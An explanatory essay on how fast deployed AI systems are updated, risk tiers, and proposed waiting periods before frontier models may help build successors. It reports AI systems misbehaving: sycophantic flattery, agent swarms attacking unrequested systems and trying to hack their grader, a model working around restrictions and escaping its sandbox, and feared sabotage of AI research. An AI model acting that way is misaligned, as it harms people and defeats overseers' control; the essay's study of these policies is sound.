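# Feedback Speed and Risk Tiers in Deployed AI Systems

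## How deployed AI systems are updated, and what a risk tier is

A deployed AI system is one that is in use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or a program that ranks job applicants or reads X-rays. Its developer usually keeps changing it after release, and many of the changes come from watching what users do with it. A system's feedback cycle is the process of observing its behaviour, changing it, and observing it again. The release cycle is narrower and covers only the time and steps between one version reaching users and the next. Some developers now complete a feedback cycle in an afternoon, and people disagree about whether the law should allow this where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Many proposals for slowing developers down rely on risk tiers. A risk tier is a class of AI systems that carries its own set of duties because of the harm those systems could do.

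### The feedback cycle, step by step

The update cycle has five steps. A signal arrives, such as a run of complaints or an accident report. The developer diagnoses the fault behind it, changes the system, tests the change and releases it.

OpenAI took ChatGPT through this loop twice in quick succession in April 2025, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the timings. The company had retrained GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It ran automated tests and safety checks on the new version, had in-house experts talk to it, and tried it on a small number of users. The results looked good, though some of the experts said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fed their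 anger.

The second cycle of feedback and correction was faster. By Sunday, after watching early use for two days, staff knew the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the text instructions a model receives before every conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A rule could slow any of the last three steps by restricting training on raw user ratings, setting a minimum list of tests, or making a finished version wait before release. Slowing the first two steps would be counterproductive, since that is where the developer finds out about harm. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, favors speed in those steps. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines post-market monitoring as collecting experience from use to spot any need for immediate correction.

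Waiting before release is the simplest of these to write into law, but it can delay repairs as well as faults. A two-week wait on every release would have held back the sycophantic update and given OpenAI's uneasy testers time to press their case. Unless the rule made an exception, it would also have held back Sunday night's repair.

### What can change, and how fast

Four things about a deployed system can change. Its weights are the numbers inside the model that are set by training, and changing them requires retraining. Its system prompt is ordinary text that an employee can edit. Its tools and permissions determine what it can do, such as run code or spend money. The number of people exposed to it can grow from a thousand to a hundred million without any change to the software.

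An update can matter a good deal even if it doesn't change the model's weights. At about 3:15 a.m. one day in May 2025, someone edited the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The person who made the edit bypassed the usual review of prompt changes, according to a company statement carried by VentureBeat.

Well-meant edits can also make a system worse. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the weights (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, and reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an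 hour. Until a fix on 10 April, a bug cleared the reasoning again on every turn, so the assistant kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. On 16 April the company added a prompt instruction to keep replies short, which it removed on 20 April after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The default setting and the bug don't fit neatly under any of the four headings. They belong to the software around the model, which is best grouped with tools and permissions.

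This makes it hard for an outsider to know which system they are using. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a case in which the Chinese company Xiaomi swapped the underlying model but kept the identifier that other software used to call it. Routing can also change which model responds. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that requests which triggered the safeguards on one of its models, Fable 5, could go to a different model, Opus 4.8. A legal time limit that starts with each new version needs some definition of a version. EU law partly provides one through the concept of a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

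Deployed AI systems are updated at very different speeds. A prompt edit can go live within minutes. Retraining on user signals can take only hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing new versions of Cursor's coding model as often as every five hours. A single company releases new frontier models, the most capable general models of their day, every few months. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Opus 4.7 ten weeks later. Across the field, new frontier models appear more often because companies' release schedules overlap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts four companies that released major models within 25 days at the end of 2025.

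Releasing a regulated medical device takes much longer. 510(k) clearance, the most common route through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), took about 156 days on average in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis that MedTech Dive (2026) reported. Cursor could in principle ship some 750 versions in that time. Premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices, averaged nearly 599 days, though a few outliers raised that average.

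Not all of that time is due to the regulator being slow. The FDA aims to decide 90% of premarket applications within 180 "FDA days", or 320 when an advisory panel takes part. FDA days exclude the time an applicant takes to answer questions, so a decision can take longer in calendar days. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports that the agency met the target in 71 of the 73 cases from fiscal year 2025 that it had decided by the end of June. These times are also for authorising a device, and many later changes to a device need no new authorisation.

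### Staged rollout, rollback and internal deployment

Developers have two standard ways to limit the damage from a bad update. In a staged rollout, they release the new version to a small share of users, then widen the share in steps as results come in. In a rollback, they return users to an earlier version after someone finds a fault.

Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a fault can harm before the developer repairs it. Suppose a service has ten million users and a faulty update harms one user in 10,000 each day. If the developer releases it to everyone, it harms 1,000 people a day, or 5,000 if the developer takes five days to notice and repair the fault. If the developer releases it to only 1% of users, it harms 50 in the same five days. But ten cases a day are much easier to miss than a thousand, so the smaller stage may have to last longer for the developer to detect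 the fault.

A small trial reveals only what the developer measures. OpenAI tracked ratings and usage in its trial of the sycophantic model. The people in the trial liked the model, and the company had no pre-release test for flattery. After its three faulty changes, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change sits for a while before wider release.

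A developer can roll back a model before knowing what went wrong, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o. But rollback doesn't help a person who has already acted on bad advice, and a developer can't roll back copies of a model on other people's computers. For example, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* records that Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and later published the weights.

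Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that such use can be riskier than a public launch. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the company may let the model change code or start training runs, which it would never let a customer's chatbot do. Internal systems also tend to change continuously. Because no customers need a stable version, there may be no release date to trigger a rule.

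A waiting period can still apply in this setting if it is tied to a specific use of the model. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This is a minimum waiting period, a fixed time that must pass before a new model may be used for a given purpose. The 14-day wait does not specify when customers get the model.

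### Risk, and the tiers built on it

Risk is usually defined in technical work as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. The AI Act defines it more loosely, as a "combination" of the two. Multiplying lets us compare different dangers on one scale, but it can also hide the differences between them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1 million loss and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion loss both come to an expected loss of $10,000. Hardly anyone would treat them alike, because a company can absorb the smaller loss, while the larger one might ruin a great many people at once.

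Regulators usually also consider whether a harm can be undone and how many people it reaches. A fast fix protects future users but doesn't help those already harmed, so quick feedback is most valuable where mistakes are reversible. Scale matters because a single update can reach every user of a product within a day or two, as it did at OpenAI. Both considerations are among the criteria in Article 7 of the AI Act that the European Commission must weigh before it adds a new use to the law's high-risk list. That article does not allow outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights to be counted as easily reversible, however quickly the developer could patch the software.

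*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm, with the response to each category fixed in advance. It illustrates them with a grid of likelihood against severity. An 85% chance of a fairly trivial harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable. Few developers of advanced AI could fill in this grid honestly today. The memo concedes that the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate, and that most risk management in the field relies on tests of what a model can do.

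In practice, tiers are based on stand-ins for risk. *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, distinguishes the two main ones. A use-based tier depends on what people use the system for. Under the EU's AI Act, which has four risk classes as the Council of the EU lists them, software that screens job applicants is generally high-risk, whatever model it uses. A capability-based tier depends on what a model can do, regardless of how people use it. For example, a developer might test whether a model helps people make dangerous biological agents more than an internet search would, and apply stricter security if it does.

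A system's risk tier can depend on whether it is assigned by use or by capability. A small, dated model that sorts CVs is in a high tier by use but a low tier by capability. The reverse is true of a frontier model that writes birthday poems.

A system can also change tier without an update from its developer. Caputo and colleagues point out that a newly discovered jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards) can make an old model more dangerous than it was at release. New software built around the model can do the same. A developer that reassesses risk only when it releases a new version would miss both.

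### Four positions

The main proposals come down to four.

- Developers of higher-risk systems should have to go round the cycle more slowly, so that precautions can keep up. Amodei argued this for frontier models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds speed limits to a proposed law.
- Developers should release quickly and learn from use, because tests before release miss things that real users find, as OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode.
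- The speed limit should depend on the kind of change, so that a rollback goes out at once and a new permission to spend money waits, even within the same product.
- Lawmakers should not build such rules on risk tiers at all, because the tiers are too crude to carry them; the legal scholar Ebers (2024) faults the AI Act's version for closed, predefined categories and thin evidence.

People who hold these views differ partly in how much danger they will accept, but much of their disagreement is about facts. One question is whether fast feedback causes faults, as training on user ratings seems to have done with GPT-4o, or only spreads faults that better testing would have caught. Another is how long harms take to appear, since a 14-day wait can't catch a problem that surfaces after six months. It also matters whether developers learn more from a period of testing than from the same period of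 careful release, and what users lose while they wait for an improved version. It is also unclear whether two assessors would put the same hiring tool in the same tier, whether tests measure a model's capabilities well enough to assign it to a tier, and whether an inspector could tell that a company broke its waiting period on a model nobody outside has seen.

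## The case for requiring slower cycles at higher risk

Advocates of slower cycles usually want them only for higher-risk products. If a model writes a bad birthday poem, the developer can fix it the same evening and nobody is much worse off. But advocates argue that quick repair stops working as a safeguard once the possible harm is serious enough, and that developers won't slow down on their own in those cases.

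### Why repair may come too late

A rollback can't undo harm already done, and with frontier models the harm could keep growing after the developer withdraws the faulty version. In the September 2026 essay, Amodei pointed to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The damage could continue after the developer switched off the model, because that wouldn't free the hijacked computers.

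Some faults also take longer to appear than the developer takes to ship the next version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model the company trained to work on one task for a long time. In limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and closer monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. A company with a very short release cycle would find it harder to deal with such a fault. If Cursor ships a version every five hours, a problem that takes a week to appear shows up more than 30 versions after the change that caused it.

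Competition makes waiting expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), notes that a developer earns back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay shortens that brief period of high profit. Ball was complaining about government-imposed delays, but the same fact explains why a company wouldn't delay voluntarily.

Suppose a week of extra testing costs a company $200 million in sales and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion. The extra testing is worth $1 billion to society. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the testing saves it only $100 million on average. That is less than the lost sales, so the company releases without the extra testing. Letting victims sue doesn't fix this, because a bankrupt company can't pay them. Amodei would keep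 the existing liability rules and add regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is otherwise critical of Amodei's strategy, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

Outside reviewers also need time, and companies often give them little. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the periods that developers and evaluators have made public. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had seven days with GPT-4.5 but received GPT-5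 four weeks before release. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it, and many companies publish no figure, so it is a rough guide to what is normal, though it does show that a leading company may allow only three days.

These four points don't apply equally to every high-risk system. A hiring tool can do irreversible harm to an applicant, but its maker isn't in a race where a one-week lead determines which company recovers a billion dollars in training costs. The argument is strongest for frontier models, which are also the subject of the most detailed proposals.

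### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei did not always favour slowing down. According to the September essay, when others called for a pause in 2023, nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. Amodei thinks today's models are different, and that "an extra year or two" of work on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

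Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, also changed Amodei's mind. Each generation could speed up work on the next until nobody can follow what is going on. In the November essay, Amodei treats this as a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have had models write code for filtering training data, which is harmless enough. At the extreme, a model would design and train its successor with no human involved or able to understand the process. Amodei thinks that models may be able to do this soon and that no company should let them.

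Amodei proposes requiring a developer that has a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The law would initially set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day trial applies the same restriction to each new model that advances the frontier.

This rule combines both ways of defining a tier, since it selects models by capability and restricts them in one use. The developer could still sell the new model to customers on the first day and fix a sycophantic chatbot overnight. Much of the usual objection to waiting periods, that they delay fixes, therefore does not apply to this rule.

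One reason to restrict the company's researchers rather than the public release is that a model can do harm before any customer sees it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists misuse by insiders, misaligned behaviour during internal work, and theft of the weights. Delaying only the public release could make matters worse, because the company could keep using the model to build its successor while outsiders could not study it. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, advises against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

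### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

Amodei's worry depends on the claim that AI is already making AI research much faster. METR investigated this claim at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing.

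METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. METR used Anthropic's version of an index of model capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

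The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR says that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause of the faster pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately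 slows progress.

METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The 80% figure is a guess by people who saw that evidence, and outsiders can't check it.

Still, even the low end of the finding makes the reviewers' problem worse. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, 20 days of testing now allow as much progress as 28 days used to. If it is twice as fast, they allow as much as 40 days did. By the end of a fixed testing period that was long enough in 2024, the next model might now be half built.

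METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where automated research is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads METR's report as showing that it already has. The case for a speed limit is therefore mainly about the next few models, and about whether anyone will be able to put a limit in place in time.

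### How a waiting period would work

A law would have to say exactly when the wait begins and what it forbids. The most precise design is in Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026).

In Wang's scheme, the wait applies to a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves during training. The wait starts when the developer sends an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short code calculated from the weights. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so the auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one that went through the wait, without ever holding the weights.

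For a fixed number of calendar days after that, the company may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang would start at 10 days and possibly work up to 90. One reason to lengthen the wait is that more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as faults that appear only when many copies work together or when a model has a long memory.

The developer may keep training the model during the wait. Wang considered forbidding that too, but thought that developers would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the ban, ready for use as soon as it ended. So the company submits a series of checkpoints, each with its own waiting period. With a 10-day wait, staff could start using a checkpoint from 1 March on 11 March, and one from 8 March on 18 March. They would always be working with a model at least 10 days old.

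The rule covers a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If the law instead compared each checkpoint with the one just before it, a developer could avoid the rule by improving in small steps. Wang also sets an absolute capability floor, which exempts weak models, and a penalty for developers who wrongly say that a model isn't covered.

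Emergencies are an exception. If a dangerous model were doing harm and its developer had a corrected version that could stop it, the auditor could release that one checkpoint early, for that incident only. A public body would then have to confirm or revoke the decision within a set time.

Wang's rule stops all internal use except safety testing, while Amodei's stops only research on making models more capable. OpenAI's staff found the faults in the long-running model by using it, after the company's tests had missed them. Under Wang's rule, they could have found those faults during the wait only if the safety tests had resembled real work. Amodei's rule would let staff use the model for other jobs and learn from them, but it leaves more room for harm during those jobs.

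In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project had already proposed letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If Anthropic kept to the ten-week gap between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, this rule would leave its researchers about four releases behind, while a 60-day wait would leave them less than one behind.

The group sees several advantages in such a lag. It would delay the point at which a model can sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give everyone else time to react. The lag would also have its largest effect if AI progress sped up sharply, so people who doubt that this will happen would expect the rule to change little and have less reason to object.

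Auditors would have to decide whether a piece of work counts as AI research, which is harder than checking whether anyone has used a particular checkpoint. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could manage this with some trial and error. Ideally, the group would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop those exemptions if companies abused them.

It also admits that a fixed lag does not adjust to circumstances. If a company catches its model trying to corrupt the next one, it needs to withdraw the model and find out what went wrong, regardless of the schedule. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two of the group's members, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, rate a different rule as equally good or slightly better. That rule would cap the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. Ideally, they would have both rules.

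### How much time a wait would buy

Several people have run the proposed waits through a takeoff model, a simulation of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) measured the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) looked at two earlier milestones.

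| Wait | What it delays | Delay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI as good as the top human AI researchers | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | AI as good as the top human AI researchers | about 2 months | Lifland |
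| 60–90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The estimates fit together well, but this is weak confirmation, because all of them come from the AI Futures Project's model.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are so short because research continues during the wait. It uses the best model that has already finished its own wait, which is only slightly worse than the one still waiting.

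Suppose a company's newest model makes research 2 times as fast as humans working alone, and its model from two months earlier makes it 1.8 times as fast. Having to use the older model slows the company's research by a tenth, so it loses six days of progress in every sixty. Later, when progress is quicker, two months make a bigger difference. If the newest model makes research 10 times as fast and the older one only 5 times, the company loses thirty days in every sixty. These losses add up, so a 60-day wait can cause a total delay of more than 60 days. Most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

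The result therefore depends heavily on how sharply progress accelerates. If AI helps research only a little, old models are nearly as useful as new ones and the wait has almost no effect.

The estimates also depend on when the wait begins and which models it covers. Lifland assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, and called this generous. A law that covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities would exempt smaller improvements, and Congress is unlikely to pass such a law by January.

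The model's treatment of research judgement matters more than either of these. Ron Bodkin built a variant of the model for *AI Takeoff* (2026). Bodkin doubts that AI will quickly get better at telling whether a gain on a benchmark is a real improvement, since nobody can easily check the answer and train on it. If this judgement improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, Bodkin's version has AI overtaking top human experts in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. This one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, nearly five times the effect of the 60-day wait. The 126-day figure is therefore best treated as only an indication that the delay is probably months and not years.

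### Are the waits too short?

Gould and Bostock point out that four months is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of its model, Claude. Even if all progress halted for 14 days at each generation, that would delay this point by 84 days. Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only sensible thing to do is stop the car.

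Häggström's sum overstates the delay from the trial, since research wouldn't halt. The takeoff model gives 37 days, less than half as much. By the same sum, six complete halts of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, roughly meeting Amodei's goal of a year or more in the September essay. A wait during which research continues on older models falls far short of that.

If the purpose of waiting is to buy years for safety research, a 14-day wait is negligible and a 90-day wait isn't much better. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, more than the United States' lead over China allows, and so wants a pause in AI research while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

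But a wait can also give outsiders time to examine a model before it helps build the next one, and for that purpose it should be compared with the time an examination takes. The 14 days in Anthropic's trial include ten working days, half the 20 that the European code recommends. The 60 days in the proposed law include about 42. METR needed eleven weeks for its study of Anthropic, though that study covered a whole company's research rather than a single model. By this standard, the proposed law looks reasonable, but Anthropic's trial is too short even for this more modest purpose.

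Amodei describes the trial as an experiment and a "first small step", and wants the longer wait to bind all the frontier companies. The September essay argues that if developers slow down together, they gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial position or the United States' lead. The November essay adds that a company can better influence its rivals to adopt good practice when it is ahead of them. A company that waited 90 days by itself would put these advantages at risk. Häggström finds this reasoning unacceptable and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

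Lifland views the trial more favorably. If Anthropic continued it throughout a takeoff, it would achieve more than the company's six-week postponement of its next big training run, which in the model delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The trial would also give the company some practice at keeping a finished model away from its own researchers.

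## The case for fast release and learning from use

Until a developer releases a model, it can't observe how the model behaves in public use. Supporters of fast release think developers discover most faults through such use. If so, a rule that delays release also delays learning, and while it protects users from a new version's faults, it leaves them with the old version's faults for longer.

### What tests miss

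OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, starting with a small group. It had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation and malware. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of people who misused the model, often in ways that staff hadn't foreseen or had thought would be rare. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. Standard academic tests often didn't cover the misuse staff saw.

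The company also capped the length of the model's output, because staff expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study then found that the caps hardly affected how often people broke the rules, and staff came to suspect that short posts were the bigger risk. More months of testing the model on long articles wouldn't have revealed this.

Even a well-chosen test can miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A laboratory that tests 20,000 conversations has an 18% chance of seeing it. A service with a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times a day, though someone still has to notice it.

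The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff in 2026 is a more recent example. Earlier models gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one kept trying, and in one case it spent an hour finding a way around a restriction and then posted its results publicly. Some of its individual steps looked harmless, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the ones they missed were minor. This is good evidence that developers learn from use, but weaker evidence for quick public release, because the company learned this from a small, closely watched group of its own staff.

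### Small changes and quick repairs

Small, frequent updates can also make faults easier to trace. Suppose a developer releases 20 changes together and the product gets worse. If one change caused the problem, engineers can find it in four or five tests by undoing half of the remaining candidates each time. If the fault arises only when two changes combine, there are 190 possible pairs. Rolling back the whole release also removes the changes that worked. A developer that releases changes one at a time can usually suspect the latest one. Many software teams work this way, and researchers have compared them with slower teams.

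But a small change often has a small effect, which is harder to notice. As a rule, halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of users a developer must observe to detect it. All three of Anthropic's faulty changes to Claude Code were small, and the first stayed in place for 34 days. Small releases make diagnosis easier only if the developer measures the effect of each one and leaves enough time between releases to do so.

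Repairs are a stronger argument for speed, particularly when the first repair fails. If a developer needs three attempts to fix a fault and each must wait 14 days, users live with the fault for six weeks, compared with three days under daily releases. Lawmakers could exempt repairs, but then someone would have to distinguish them from ordinary updates. Restoring an old version is easy to identify as a repair, but retraining a model to stop it flattering people is harder to classify because it may change other behaviour too.

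Supporters also argue that society copes better with many small steps than with one large one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) applied this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It said a gradual transition would give people time to see the benefits and drawbacks, and governments time to write rules, "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) offers some support, noting that daily life mostly carried on as before when computers could converse well enough to pass the popular version of the Turing test. This is weak evidence about more dangerous abilities, since a machine can hold a conversation without disrupting much.

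The argument also concerns the size of the steps and provides little basis for deciding how fast they should come. Fifty small releases a year give people earlier warning than one large release, but people still have to absorb the same amount of change by the end of the year. The argument is, however, a reason to oppose any rule that delays releases while research continues at full speed, because each release would then be a bigger jump.

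### OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. The company releases a series of gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The idea goes back at least to GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. The 2022 report presented learning from use as one company's experience and added in a footnote that other developers needn't do the same. A year later, *Planning for AGI and beyond* called a "tight feedback loop" the best way to handle the challenges of deployment. OpenAI wanted to avoid situations where society has only one chance to get things right. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

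OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives the fullest statement of this case. The company had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, which would make today's systems useful mainly for practice and mean that developers should treat them with more caution than they seem to need. It now expected AGI to arrive gradually. In this "continuous world", it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because each system is the best available evidence about the next.

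OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older, more cautious approach. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who helped write the 2022 report, objected that the gradual release of GPT-2 had itself been iterative deployment, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reports a further complaint, that the new statement tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Evidence about a new model is usually incomplete, so a company that delays only when it has proof of danger will release models it would have held back if it required proof of safety.

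OpenAI's formal policy was more cautious than this suggests. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) says the company won't deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards even during development.

OpenAI has qualified its doctrine of iterative deployment much further in 2026. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that iterative deployment was among the most important things the company had worked out. He also expected periods when developers and governments would have to solve serious safety problems before going further. One such period came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment), as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development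 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical tier for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Five days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". At the end of the month OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. In November, Altman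 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

OpenAI still holds that use reveals faults that tests miss. But release is no longer its main way of learning about its most capable models, which can do harm while the company is still training or testing them. For those models, iterative deployment now means limited, monitored trials, and the company slows training when the safeguards aren't ready. This approach is much closer to Amodei's position than the March 2025 statement was.

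### Releasing the precautions early

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should develop their safety practices the way they develop their products, by releasing early versions and improving them.

Older industries have better-defined risks than AI does. American nuclear regulators quantify a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators look for health effects they have specified in advance. AI developers face a much wider and vaguer set of dangers, and the worst of them have no past accidents to count. Karnofsky thinks mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop. Some people conclude that AI development should stop until then, and others that regulation should wait. Karnofsky finds neither option appealing because the wait might be so long.

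Karnofsky instead wants companies to publish rough "if-then commitments" and keep revising them. These are promises to apply certain safeguards if a company's models develop certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI labelled its first framework "Beta", and Google DeepMind called its own "exploratory". Critics fault these documents for vagueness, but Karnofsky thinks the realistic alternative is no commitments at all. A more useful test would be how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it left open. The companies weren't doing especially well by that test in December 2024, when Karnofsky found few public revisions.

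Legislatures can't revise their work so easily. Each amendment means another political fight, and an agency's powers are hard to take away once it has them. Karnofsky therefore suggests laws that, for example, require outside audits but leave the details to companies. Lawmakers could also set up institutes that only give advice at first, and expand their powers if they earn trust. A 60-day wait written into a statute is an early guess that may need changing. Amodei's plan partly deals with this by letting an agency lengthen the wait.

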